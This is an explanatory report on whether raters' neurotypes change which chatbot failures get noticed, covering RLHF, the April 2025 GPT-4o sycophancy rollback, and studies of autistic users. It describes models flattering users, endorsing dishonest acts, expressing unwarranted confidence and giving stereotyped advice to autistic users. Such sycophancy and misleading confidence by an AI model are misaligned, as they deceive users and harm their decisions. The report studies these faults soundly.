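# Whether a rater's neurotype changes which AI model failures get noticed

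## Raters, model failures and neurotypes

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn part of their behaviour from human opinion. Their developers pay or ask people, called raters or annotators, to read answers and mark which ones are good. Red-teamers are testers who deliberately try to make a model fail. Raters differ in which failures they notice, possibly in part because of neurotype, a broad pattern of cognitive functioning such as autistic, ADHD, dyslexic or neurotypical. Autistic and other neurodivergent raters might notice flattery or false certainty that neurotypical raters miss, or the reverse might be true. No controlled study appears to have compared the groups on such faults, so any answer relies on indirect evidence, which is easy to over-interpret when terms are used loosely.

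### How a human judgement gets into a model

Raters' preferences shape AI models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still being updated (Lambert, 2025), describes the basic method. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect people's preferences between answers and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, the language model produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and developers adjust the language model towards answers that score well. No human reads most of the answers in that last stage, so the reward model stands in for the raters and misses what they tended to miss.

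Raters mostly compare answers instead of grading them, because people are inconsistent when they assign numbers. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes the usual method, in which developers show a person two outputs and ask which is better. Some forms offer a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". If the scale has an even number of points, the rater cannot choose a tie. Lambert notes that developers still generally reduce these ratings to which answer won.

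The reward model gives each answer a score, r. In the standard version, the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. If ten raters compare a flattering answer with a blunt one and seven choose the flattering one, the gap that best fits their choices is ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in favour of flattery. The three who chose the blunt answer narrow the gap, but training still pushes the model towards flattery. If two of the seven were replaced with people who share the minority's view, the gap would fall to zero. So the make-up of a rating pool can matter a good deal when opinion is fairly evenly split, and much less when a small minority sees something that nearly everyone else misses.

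Preference data usually records which answer a rater chose but not why. A statistical survey with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), reproduces a pair of answers from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", who had left office years before. GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa "as of my last update", and added that political positions can change and that it is good to check the latest sources. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer, perhaps because the name was right, because they liked the caution, or simply because it was a full sentence. The reward model receives the whole answer, including the hedge, as the winner.

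As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both can be wrong. If both flatter the user, a rater who notices the flattery cannot object to it by choosing between them. Some interfaces also let raters rate the conversation overall or write a note, though a note only helps if someone reads it.

A safety rater reads a single answer or conversation and marks whether it is harmful or breaks a written policy. Developers use those marks to train filters or to test a model before release. Red-teamers write their own prompts to look for failures and submit the transcript when they find one. In both jobs, the person often has to recognise a fault without another answer to compare it with.

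Live users also give feedback, through thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons or occasional requests to pick between two answers. Companies train on these clicks for some products and only use them to compare models for others. Live users are judging answers to their own questions, so they may favor flattering answers. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also label the answers, given the risk of sycophancy.

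It is hard to say how much the judging still depends on people. AI models now do part of it, and according to Lambert, the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

### Sycophancy, hedging and misleading confidence

A model is sycophantic when it agrees with, praises or sides with the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Suppose a user shares a plan for a café with monthly rent of £3,000 and expected takings of £2,500, and asks for an opinion before quitting their job. The model replies that the plan is wonderfully thoughtful, that the user's passion shines through, and that they sound ready to take the leap. The reply is friendly and contains no false figures, but it doesn't mention that the rent alone exceeds the expected takings. A rater who checks only for factual errors could easily pass it.

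Hedging is wording that weakens a claim, such as "may" or "it is possible that". It becomes a fault when it does not match the real uncertainty. For example, water boils at a lower temperature on a high mountain than at sea level. A model asked whether this is true hedges too much if it answers that it may be so under some conditions, that sources could differ, and that a qualified expert can advise. GPT-4's caution about the South African president was more justified, because a model's training data stops at some date and presidents change. Sensible raters will disagree about whether it also needed to tell the user to check.

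Misleading confidence is wording that signals more certainty than the model's accuracy justifies. For example, a user asks when a small town's library opened, and the model, which has no reliable information, replies that it opened on 14 May 1911. The sentence looks like a correct one, and a rater who does not know the date can judge it only by its tone. Strictly, one answer is not enough to establish the fault. If the model states dates without hedging and is right half the time, the wording misleads even when a date is correct.

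A rater who simply dislikes hedges will object to the mountain answer and reward the library one as a matter of stylistic preference. Noticing that an answer's wording doesn't match the real uncertainty is a different ability, and a finding that some group of people prefers direct language does not show that the group has it.

### Neurotypes, and who counts as having one

Mathur, Tarbox and colleagues (2026), in *Listening with Humility*, define a neurotype as a group of people who share neurological structures and functions that affect how they interact with their environment. In practice, people use the word for a broad pattern of cognition, without scanning a rater's brain. A neurodivergent person has a neurotype other than the one their society treats as typical, and a neurotypical person has no neurodivergent condition. Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *A transdiagnostic approach to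 neurodiversity in a representative population sample*, distinguish the two by frequency, with the more common cognitive profiles counted as neurotypical.

The line between neurotypical and neurodivergent is not firm. Praslova (2026), in *Fair foundations*, observes that a normal profile among Viking raiders would differ from a normal one among modern Canadians. She credits the word "neurodivergent" to the activist Kassiane Asasumasu, who meant it broadly, and says it can also cover anxiety and the after-effects of brain trauma. A result about "neurodivergent raters" might therefore come from a sample with few autistic people.

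The World Health Organization (WHO) fact sheet *Autism* (2025) describes autism as a diverse group of conditions involving some degree of difficulty with social interaction and communication, along with atypical patterns of activity and behaviour, such as a focus on details or unusual reactions to sensations. WHO estimates that about 1 person in 127 was autistic in 2021. Autistic people's intellectual functioning ranges from profound impairment to superior levels, and people who rate chatbot answers for a living come from only part of that range. Many in the autistic community prefer "autistic person" to "person with autism", though Arbey, Demily and Soumier (2026), in *Diversity of words and words for diversity*, report no universal consensus.

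ADHD, or attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, is a persistent pattern of inattention, hyperactivity-impulsivity, or both. According to *ADHD in Adults*, from the US National Institute of Mental Health, a diagnosis requires that the pattern make it hard to function in at least two areas of life and that symptoms began before age 12. Difficulty staying on task could plausibly affect a rater who makes hundreds of similar comparisons, but any claim about which faults the rater would miss would be a guess.

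*Toward a consensus on dyslexia* (Carroll, Holden and colleagues, 2025) defines dyslexia as a set of processing difficulties that affect how people learn to read and spell. The study put statements to nearly sixty experts and generally kept those that at least 80% accepted. The main markers are difficulties with reading fluency and spelling, and severity varies along a continuum. The panel also found little evidence for the popular idea that dyslexia brings creative or visual-spatial advantages, though Praslova cites dyslexic scholars who disagree.

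Autism and dyslexia each frequently occur together with ADHD, so a researcher who compares autistic with non-autistic raters may partly be comparing people with and without ADHD. "Non-autistic" is also a broader term than "neurotypical" because it rules out only autism.

Researchers group people by clinical diagnosis, self-identification or questionnaire score, and the method changes who is in the group. Studies that use diagnosis also differ in whether they verify it. In *Phenotypical divergence between self-reported and clinically ascertained autism*, Banker, Schafer and colleagues (2024) recruited autistic adults whose diagnoses clinicians had confirmed. In *Reduced Susceptibility to the Dunning–Kruger Effect in Autistic Employees*, Hartman, Glassman and Hartman (2025) accepted participants' own reports of a diagnosis.

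Self-identification requires no clinician, so it includes people whom diagnosis leaves out. Ahuvia, Gurbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying as Autistic Without a Formal Diagnosis*, compared 147 self-identified autistic adults in the United States with 115 diagnosed ones. The two groups had similar autistic traits, but 53.5% of the self-identified group were cisgender women, against 27.0% of the diagnosed group. Carik, Ping and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Large Language Models Through a Neurodivergent Lens*, relied on a loose form of self-identification when they analysed posts in Reddit communities for autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety.

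Questionnaire scores select yet another group of people. The best-known questionnaire is the Autism-Spectrum Quotient, or AQ, on which people rate their own autistic traits. A high score is not a diagnosis. In *Theta-gamma phase amplitude coupling serves as a marker of social cognition*, a study of brain rhythms, three of the 49 people in the "high autistic-traits" group reported an autism diagnosis. Results from high scorers may not apply to diagnosed people, since Banker and colleagues found that the two groups behaved differently in social tasks despite similar self-ratings.

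### Four steps in noticing a failure

Saying that a rater "noticed" the flattery in the café answer combines four separate steps. The rater has to perceive the feature, which here means registering both the praise and the missing sum. The rater then has to interpret it, perhaps as a verdict on the plan or as politeness, judge it a fault, and report it with a mark, a comment or a choice.

Two raters who both give the café answer 4 out of 5, for "good", could still have differed at any of the steps if something later cancelled the difference.

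Two raters can differ in what they perceive and still both give the reply a 4. One never compares the rent with the takings and sees a pleasant reply to a hopeful message. The other compares them at once, but assumes that the user has done so too and only wants encouragement.

Both raters may instead notice the praise and the gap in the figures but interpret the praise differently. One reads "ready to take the leap" as advice to resign, and thinks an adult can weigh advice. The other reads it as a stock phrase with little meaning, like "kind regards". The double empathy problem would apply at this step. It is the thesis that misunderstanding between autistic and non-autistic people is mutual, and not solely an autistic deficit.

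Two raters might instead agree that the model told someone to quit a job for a losing business, but disagree about whether that is a fault. One believes an assistant should support its user's decisions. The other thinks the answer is bad, but knows that the company compares each rater's scores with everyone else's, and settles for a 4 to stay close to them.

Finally, both raters may think the flattery is bad but not report it. One wants to record it, but the form only has boxes for "inaccurate", "offensive" and "unsafe". The other means to write a comment but is paid per item, so moves on to the next one.

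If one rater gives a response a 4 and another gives it a 2, the scores don't show whether the raters differed in noticing a fault, judging it or reporting it, and either rater could have any neurotype. The remedy depends on where they differed. Adding a box to the form helps a rater who had nowhere to record a complaint, but not one who never compared the figures. If they judged the same fault differently, neither is necessarily wrong. In that case, adding raters who object to flattery would change what the model is trained to do without helping people notice more faults.

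Existing research usually bears on only one of these steps. Hartman and colleagues cite earlier evidence that autistic employees are less susceptible to the bystander effect, the tendency to hold back from acting when other people are present, and infer that such employees are more likely to speak up when they see something wrong at work. If that holds for raters, it concerns reporting and gives no reason to think that they would have spotted the missing £500. In the Reddit posts that Carik and colleagues collected, anyone complaining about a chatbot had already got through all four steps, and people who stopped at an earlier one left no complaint to count.

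## Which failures unselected raters miss

To tell whether autistic raters notice more or less flattery or false certainty than others, researchers first need a baseline for how much people in general notice. That baseline comes from unselected raters, who are ordinary chatbot users and online volunteers recruited without regard to neurotype. These groups include some neurodivergent people whom the researchers did not identify, so a later study could not use their averages as a neurotypical control.

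### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

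The GPT‑4o update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked like an improvement by itself. One added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the clicks probably made the sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. The company called this an early assessment and gave no measurements for the separate changes. Its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

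Before the release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. None of the tests it used to approve a release tracked sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their clicks, preferences and usage with those of other users. The people who tried the new version seemed to like it.

OpenAI's own staff had also tested the model by talking to it, which the company informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI gave more weight to good test results and users' approval than to a few testers' impressions, and later called that the wrong decision.

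By the Sunday after the release, the company had concluded from usage data and feedback that something was wrong. Late that night, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

The two accounts only partly support the conclusion that the testers were perceptive and the users oblivious. The testers noticed something and reported it, but they apparently interpreted it as a matter of tone, and their managers overruled them. The users in the A/B test may have missed the flattery, or they may have noticed it and enjoyed it, since either could lead to a thumbs-up.

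The testers also had advantages unrelated to neurotype. OpenAI describes them as experienced model designers who had internalized its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. OpenAI did not report the number of testers, their neurotypes, or how many of them thought something was off. The incident is good evidence that average user approval can hide sycophancy, but it provides no evidence about whether neurotype affects who notices it.

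Scale may partly explain why the complaints came only after launch. OpenAI said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one user in a thousand disliked the flattery enough to complain, an A/B test on 5,000 people would produce about five complaints, too few to move an average much, while the full audience would produce half a million. OpenAI did not say who had complained. Some autistic users have complained about chatbot flattery, but nobody has shown that they were over-represented among the people who complained that week.

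### Sycophantic answers get better ratings

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, March 2026) reports a controlled study of how people respond to sycophancy. The researchers first measured how often 11 models sided with users, then ran three preregistered experiments on 2,405 people in the United States.

For the first part, they gave the models 11,587 prompts and calculated an action endorsement rate:

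endorsement rate = answers that explicitly affirm the user's action / (answers that explicitly affirm it + answers that explicitly do not)

The headline result, which excludes neutral answers, is that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. This figure is easy to misread. A preprint of the same name by Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) gives the underlying figures for the first set of prompts, which were ordinary requests for advice. Human advisers affirmed the user in 39% of the answers that took a side, and the models averaged about 87%. The gap is 48 percentage points, and the models affirmed users more than twice as often as people did. The second set was 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged all of these posters to be at fault, but the models sided with them 51% of the time.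 The third set described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four dilemmas from the Reddit forum. In one, a man tells relatives about his wife's pregnancy while staying with his brother, whose wife miscarried three weeks earlier. Participants then read a reply that either supported or criticised what they had supposedly done. The first experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like. The second, which was not in the preprint, varied whether the researchers attributed the reply to a person or an AI. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns.

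The table compares people who got the sycophantic version with those who got the critical one. Both outcomes use a seven-point scale, and the percentages show the change relative to the critical version.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma, warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 (62%) | −1.45 (28%) |
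| Written dilemma, reply attributed to a person or an AI | 801 | +1.53 (43%) | −1.03 (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 (25%) | −0.49 (10%) |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read support. Yet participants rated the sycophantic replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the sycophantic AI more, and in the first and third experiments they were 13% more willing to use it again. The preference appeared in both the written dilemmas and the live chat. The written dilemmas are closer to a paid rater's job, since a rater usually judges an answer to somebody else's problem.

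A warm tone made no detectable difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. A rater who objects only to gushing would therefore miss a good deal of sycophancy. Stanford's summary of the research, *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, gives the example of a user who had pretended to a girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model excused the deception in a detached tone, replying that the user's actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

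The evidence on whether participants recognised the sycophancy is weaker than the evidence on what they preferred. After the preprint's two experiments, the researchers used GPT-4o to search participants' written impressions for descriptions of the AI as objective or unbiased. These appeared in 7% of the impressions of the sycophantic AI and 8% of those of the critical one, a difference that was not statistically significant. According to Stanford's summary, this suggests that users could not tell when an AI was being too agreeable. That goes too far, because more than nine in ten people in each group never raised the subject. Each participant also saw only one version, so they had nothing to compare it with. In the same summary, the senior author, Dan Jurafsky, says that users know models flatter them but don't notice the effect on themselves.

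The comparison was also uneven, because Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical AI in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". People preferred approval to condemnation, which is not quite the same as preferring flattery to a fair assessment. The researchers acknowledge that they did not include a neutral version, and explain that people often took neutral replies as approval.

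Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, used a fairer alternative, an "objective" assistant instructed to judge claims on their merits and disagree where appropriate while staying respectful. They compared it with mildly and strongly sycophantic versions of the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, and with the model given no special instructions. In a test where a simulated user kept pressing for a different answer, the objective version was accurate 81.9% of the time, the uninstructed model 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

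They then assigned 200 people to discuss three contested policies, such as a four-day working week, each with one of the four versions. Another 198 got feedback on emails they had drafted. Participants rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the uninstructed model. So people marked down an assistant for disagreeing even when it had instructions to be polite. But they did not rate the sycophantic versions above the uninstructed model. With about 50 people per version, each study could have missed a small preference, but the result doesn't support the idea that people always want more flattery. The uninstructed model already agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time on one benchmark, which may have been enough for most people.

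The accuracy figures came from a separate test, so participants had not necessarily seen the model abandon a correct answer. Their ratings reflect what they liked in conversation and aren't evidence that people would forgive an error they had caught.

### People can see sycophancy when someone asks about it

When researchers ask about sycophancy directly, ordinary people recognise it well. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated chatbots built to be high or low in sycophancy. The average ratings differed by 2.32 standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology study. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a randomly chosen rating of a high-sycophancy bot would exceed one of a low-sycophancy bot about 95% of the time. Participants distinguished the bots very clearly on uncritical agreement and obsequiousness, and much less clearly on excitement.

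That weakens the idea that most people are blind to flattery. But a question about uncritical agreement tells them what to look for, and bots built to differ are easy to tell apart. A rater who only has to say which answer is better gets no such prompt. Raters may often be able to perceive the agreement, and would report it if asked, but count it as helpfulness. If so, adding a question about sycophancy to the rating form might achieve more than changing who fills it in. None of these studies compared the two.

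Users who catch sycophancy unprompted often rely on outside information. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes how ChatGPT users say they do it. Some spot superlative praise, or closing remarks that seem designed to keep them talking. Others show the model work whose quality they already know, pretend to be a second person, or compare its answers with a search engine, a book or another model. Some noticed a change between releases. A rater with a single answer and a few minutes can look for suspicious praise, but can seldom use the other methods. The users who described these methods were already suspicious, so their accounts are little evidence of how many others never became suspicious.

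### What readers infer from confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how well readers can judge from a model's wording whether its answer is correct. They showed each of 301 native English speakers in the United States 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation. Participants estimated the probability that each answer was correct, without seeing the probabilities the model had assigned to possible answers. The researchers used the model's probabilities to measure its internal confidence and compared it with the participants' estimates.

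GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The researchers chose many questions the models were unsure about, so accuracy ranged from 50% to 63%.

They used two measures. The first, expected calibration error, sorts estimates into bands, such as all those between 80% and 90%, and compares the average estimate in each band with the share of answers that were actually right:

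calibration error = Σ (nₘ / N) × |average estimateₘ − accuracyₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of estimates in band m, and N is the total. If people in a band say 90% on average and the model is right 60% of the time, that band contributes an error of 0.3, weighted by its share of all estimates (nₘ/N). The second measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect discrimination gives 1.

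The models' internal confidence had an AUC of about 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.59 to 0.60, only a little better than guessing. They were also less well calibrated than the models, on the multiple-choice questions mainly because they trusted the answers too much.

A rater can be well calibrated without being able to tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5 was right on 55% of its questions, so a rater who gave every answer a 55% chance of being right would have almost perfect calibration and no ability to pick out the errors. If raters of one neurotype trusted confident answers less, their calibration might look better simply because they were more sceptical of every answer.

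In a second experiment, the researchers had the models write explanations that began with phrases such as "I am sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am not sure". Participants' estimates followed the wording closely. People therefore understood hedges, and the ordinary explanations had failed to convey the model's uncertainty. When the researchers looked only at cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people became better calibrated and better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

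Longer explanations also made people more confident without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements of about nine words, a difference too small to mean much.

Raters can't detect a model's uncertainty by reading closely if the model's wording doesn't express it. A group of raters could still do better than average by knowing the subject, finding a flaw in the reasoning, or giving less weight to length and fluency. But participants who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% were no better at judging the model's answers on it. On the multiple-choice questions, participants usually adopted the model's answer.

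GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 are old models, but later work has found similar results. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) cites recent evidence that models' hedging words still do not reliably match their underlying certainty. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which a confident tone raised trust even in wrong answers.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports an experiment in which people's ability to tell correct actions from incorrect ones depended on what the messages contained. The 210 participants read the record of a puzzle task in which one partner, the "Worker", responds to an instruction to place a piece. They then rated how likely the Worker was to have placed it correctly. With generic messages, they gave correct and incorrect placements almost the same score. Correct placements scored 16.8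 points higher out of 100 with more detailed messages and 27.7 points higher with hedged messages, which was about as good as letting participants see the board.

Length did not help in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, but detail helped here, perhaps because a description of a move gives the reader something to check. Sounding unsure was not enough. In an exploratory "self-hedged" condition, participants found the Worker about as unconfident as in the hedged condition, but the gap between correct and incorrect placements was only 8.8 points. A rater who rewards hedging as such would miss the difference between the two conditions.

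### Which individual differences the researchers measured

Cheng and colleagues collected the most information about their participants. The preprint lists age, gender, race, attitudes to AI, knowledge and use of AI, and a ten-item questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as agreeableness and neuroticism. It does not list neurotype or any measure of autistic traits.

Some of these characteristics, such as agreeableness, gender and AI use, predicted how participants rated the AIs in general. That doesn't show that one group detects sycophancy better, because its members might score every answer higher or lower. The relevant test is whether a trait changes the gap between ratings of sycophantic and critical answers. In the *Science* paper, no trait reliably changed that gap for quality, trust or willingness to return. In the first experiment, people with more positive attitudes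 to AI were more easily convinced that they were in the right, but according to the preprint, this did not replicate in the live chat.

These null results don't rule out differences between groups. When a sample is split in half, the difference between the effects in the two halves has twice the standard error of the overall effect, so an experiment with 800 people can detect a general preference and still miss a moderate difference between groups. The problem is much worse for a small minority. At the WHO's estimate of 1 autistic person in 127, the three experiments together would have included about 19 autistic people, spread across the sycophantic and critical versions. The true number could be higher or lower, since people who join online panels are not a random sample of the population.

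Steyvers and colleagues reported only their participants' age, sex and self-rated expertise. At the same rate, their sample would have included two or three autistic people. Naveed and Fain asked participants about their experience with chatbots and, in the writing study, their familiarity with the English test they had adapted the tasks from.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible to sycophantic AI. Their conclusion is reasonable because the effect persisted across the traits they measured, but they did not test it in autistic people or any other neurotype group.

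## What neurodivergent users report about chatbots

The experiments on unselected raters did not consider neurotype, so the closest evidence is what neurodivergent people say about chatbots. Researchers have collected many of these reports, mainly to help design better tools, but none of them set out to learn who notices faults.

Carik and colleagues searched 61 Reddit communities for posts about AI from November 2022 to January 2024. Only 27 communities, for autism, ADHD, dyslexia and social anxiety, had enough material, and the researchers categorised 1,653 of the roughly 55,000 posts, comments and replies there. *I Use ChatGPT to Humanize My Words* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) began with 6,013 posts from Reddit, X and Tumblr that mentioned both ChatGPT and autism. GPT-4o-mini filtered out news, hypotheticals and other people's stories, and the first author sorted the remaining 3,984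 posts into themes.

In *Reimagining Support*, Carik, Izaac and colleagues (2025) surveyed 200 autistic adults in the United States about using AI to cope with negative self-talk, the inner voice that tells people they are worthless or about to fail. In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) generated 345,000 pieces of advice from six models, then interviewed 11 autistic adults about examples of that advice.

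Of these four teams, only Wohn and colleagues showed neurodivergent people specific chatbot answers and asked what they thought of them. The other three gathered general opinions, memories and wishes.

### Flattery

Some autistic users notice sycophancy. One poster in Ma and colleagues' collection warned people who were using ChatGPT to diagnose themselves that it "is coded to agree with you." Another described talking ChatGPT into calling itself "autism-adjacent." The researchers classify such posts as reinforcement of delusional thinking, in which a chatbot agrees with a paranoid idea or an obsessive health worry. That theme accounts for 18 of the 50 codes they assigned to risks. The codes are labels for ideas in the posts, so this does not mean that 36% of users had the problem.

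A third poster had ChatGPT write a questionnaire based on the diagnostic criteria for autism, and said it confirmed "without a shadow of a doubt" that they were autistic. They may well have been right. They were pleased to have used ChatGPT this way, but the first poster, who also identified as autistic, had warned against it.

Ma and colleagues argue that the danger lies in autistic users' "inability to distinguish between emotional validation and factual confirmation". The posts they studied can't support that claim, because nobody tested the ability and the people who complained about agreeable answers had made the distinction.

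The Reddit study has no category for flattery. The closest comment is an autistic user's worry that people will let AI replace human company because it "can say exactly the right psychological thing". The researchers paraphrased posts to protect privacy, so the wording is partly theirs. Other users liked the warmth, including an autistic poster who felt emotional at ChatGPT's kindness and thought it showed more humanity than most humans do. The researchers stopped collecting posts more than a year before the GPT-4o update of April 2025, so the study can't show how autistic users reacted to it.

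ChatGPT users in general make much the same complaints. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, users who weren't selected for neurotype complained that flattering opening lines got in the way. One wrote that ChatGPT 5 "agrees with everything" and was the worst for mental health. That comment would be hard to tell apart from the autistic poster's warning.

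Two of Wohn and colleagues' interviewees thought that when a user mentioned being autistic, the model changed its advice to fit an assumption about what an autistic person would want to hear. The user had stated no such wish, so a rater looking for agreement with the user's opinion would find none. The interviewees were comparing answers with and without the mention of autism, a comparison that isn't available to someone chatting at home or a rater shown only one answer.

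### Vague and wordy answers

Autistic users object more often to wordy text with little content than to words like "may" or "perhaps", which few of the complaints concern. One of Wohn and colleagues' interviewees called the default answers "word vomit", and another wanted advice that was "more direct, straightforward". A participant in the self-talk survey did not want "generic feel-good advice". An autistic Reddit user who often used ChatGPT to search for words came closest to complaining about hedging. When autism came up, ChatGPT sometimes replied with stock reminders that the spectrum is varied and that some ways of discussing autism are inappropriate.

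Carik and colleagues' survey only weakly supports the idea that autistic people want plain facts and no padding. On a five-point scale of usefulness, participants rated a factual tone 3.59, a friendly one 3.53, an empathetic one 3.42 and an encouraging one 3.41. One participant thought a machine "should sound like a machine", while another hoped for the popular author Brené Brown "in chatbot form". The survey included no non-autistic people, who might also have rated a factual tone slightly above the others.

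A chatbot may also hedge less with users who mention their neurotype. Gupta and Buryi (2026), in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*, collected 576 answers from a GPT-5 chat model and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models gave some answers with no background information and others after receiving a profile of a user who was autistic, ADHD, dyslexic, or both autistic and ADHD. With a profile, softening words such as "maybe" and "might" fell from about two per answer to fewer than 0.5.

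The profiles also described how the user liked to communicate, so the neurotype label may not have caused the drop by itself. Gupta and Buryi also did not check whether the missing hedges were justified. If only some were, a user with such a profile would see less needless caution and more misleading confidence than a neurotypical user who asked the same question. Any difference in their complaints could then come from the different answers they received rather than from differences between the users.

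### Misplaced certainty

People in all four sets of Reddit communities worried about false information. Carik and colleagues report that it made up 54.55% of the concerns in autism communities, 80% in ADHD communities and 75% in dyslexia communities. But concerns were a small part of the discussion. Multiplying these percentages by the share of items that raised concerns puts false information in about 2% of the autism items, 4% of the ADHD items and 6% of the dyslexia items.

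The example from an autism community is a warning to check what AI says about autism, because it is sometimes wrong and was trained on an internet full of misinformation. This is sensible advice, but anyone could give it without ever having caught a chatbot in an error, whereas detecting misleading confidence requires doubting the particular sentence that deserves it.

In the self-talk survey, participants were more concerned that AI would misinterpret their thoughts or feelings (a mean of 3.73 out of 5) than about harmful information (2.97). Compared with participants who used language models for mental health support, those who did not use them at all had about 3.2 times the odds of giving a higher rating to the concern that AI would fail to understand their emotions. The non-users may be right, but their ratings reflect expectation rather than failures they noticed in a model's answers.

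### Stereotyped advice

Stereotyping is the only fault that researchers both measured in the models and asked autistic people about. Wohn and colleagues turned 12 common stereotypes about autism into everyday dilemmas. In one, a worker feels drained after a long day and has to decide whether to accept colleagues' invitation to drinks or politely decline. The researchers gave the models many versions of each dilemma, with and without a statement that the user was autistic.

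Claude 3.5 Haiku recommended declining social invitations 15.5% of the time when the user did not mention autism and 74.4% when they did. The researchers expressed such shifts as a gap, the difference between the two rates divided by the larger one:

gap = |74.4 − 15.5| / 74.4 = 0.79

Across the six models, mentioning autism made advice to decline about 2.4 times as likely on average. Most models also became more likely to advise against dates, confrontations and unfamiliar choices. Shifts were statistically significant in 36 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype. The models are fairly old and mostly small or cheap, and the researchers forced them to choose between two options, so the exact rates may not carry over to current chatbots.

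The researchers also checked whether "I am autistic" had the same effect as stating a stereotypical trait directly, such as being introverted. The effects often differed, with an average correlation between 0.01 and 0.33 depending on the model. A more general caution towards autistic users also seems to have influenced the responses.

Each interviewee looked at three charts of these shifts and three pairs of written answers. They disagreed sharply about the same advice. When a model discouraged a user from asking someone out, one interviewee was "outright pissed off" and feared it could do real harm, while another thought it "kind of makes sense". One welcomed cautious advice as protection from burnout, but another objected that "it's keeping you safe. It's not helping you be you." The researchers had shown all of them the caution, so they had all noticed it but differed over whether it was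 a fault. A panel of autistic raters would presumably split similarly, and a majority vote would hide the disagreement.

Some verdicts also changed during the interview. Many interviewees who saw a chart first assumed that the model had been biased or condescending, but they were often more forgiving after reading the accompanying explanation, which a model had written for its choice. One interviewee had expected condescension, found that the stated reason was the autistic person's comfort, and said, "I jumped to a conclusion that was more negative than the reality."

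That may be so, but the models still steered autistic users away from social events far more often than other users, and the interviews could not establish whether comfort was the real reason. A rater normally sees a single answer with its reasons, which made these interviewees more lenient, but not the chart that made them suspicious. Nothing suggests that this is limited to autistic people, and Steyvers and colleagues found that longer explanations also raised the confidence of unselected readers.

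Another stereotyped kind of advice encourages masking, or hiding autistic traits to fit in. Gupta and Buryi had two language models score chatbots' answers from 0 to 4 for how much they encouraged masking. No neurodivergent people scored the answers. Telling the chatbots about the user's neurotype barely changed the average scores, which went from 0.56 to 0.58 for Claude and from 0.78 to 0.76 for GPT. Explicitly instructing the chatbots not to recommend masking lowered the averages to 0.31 and 0.50.

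Posts in Ma and colleagues' study describe a kind of masking that would be much harder to rate. One poster had relied on ChatGPT for emails until they couldn't send one without it, and called the result "the ultimate masking". The harm built up over many emails, each of which may have been polite and accurate, so a rater who read only one might have had nothing to flag.

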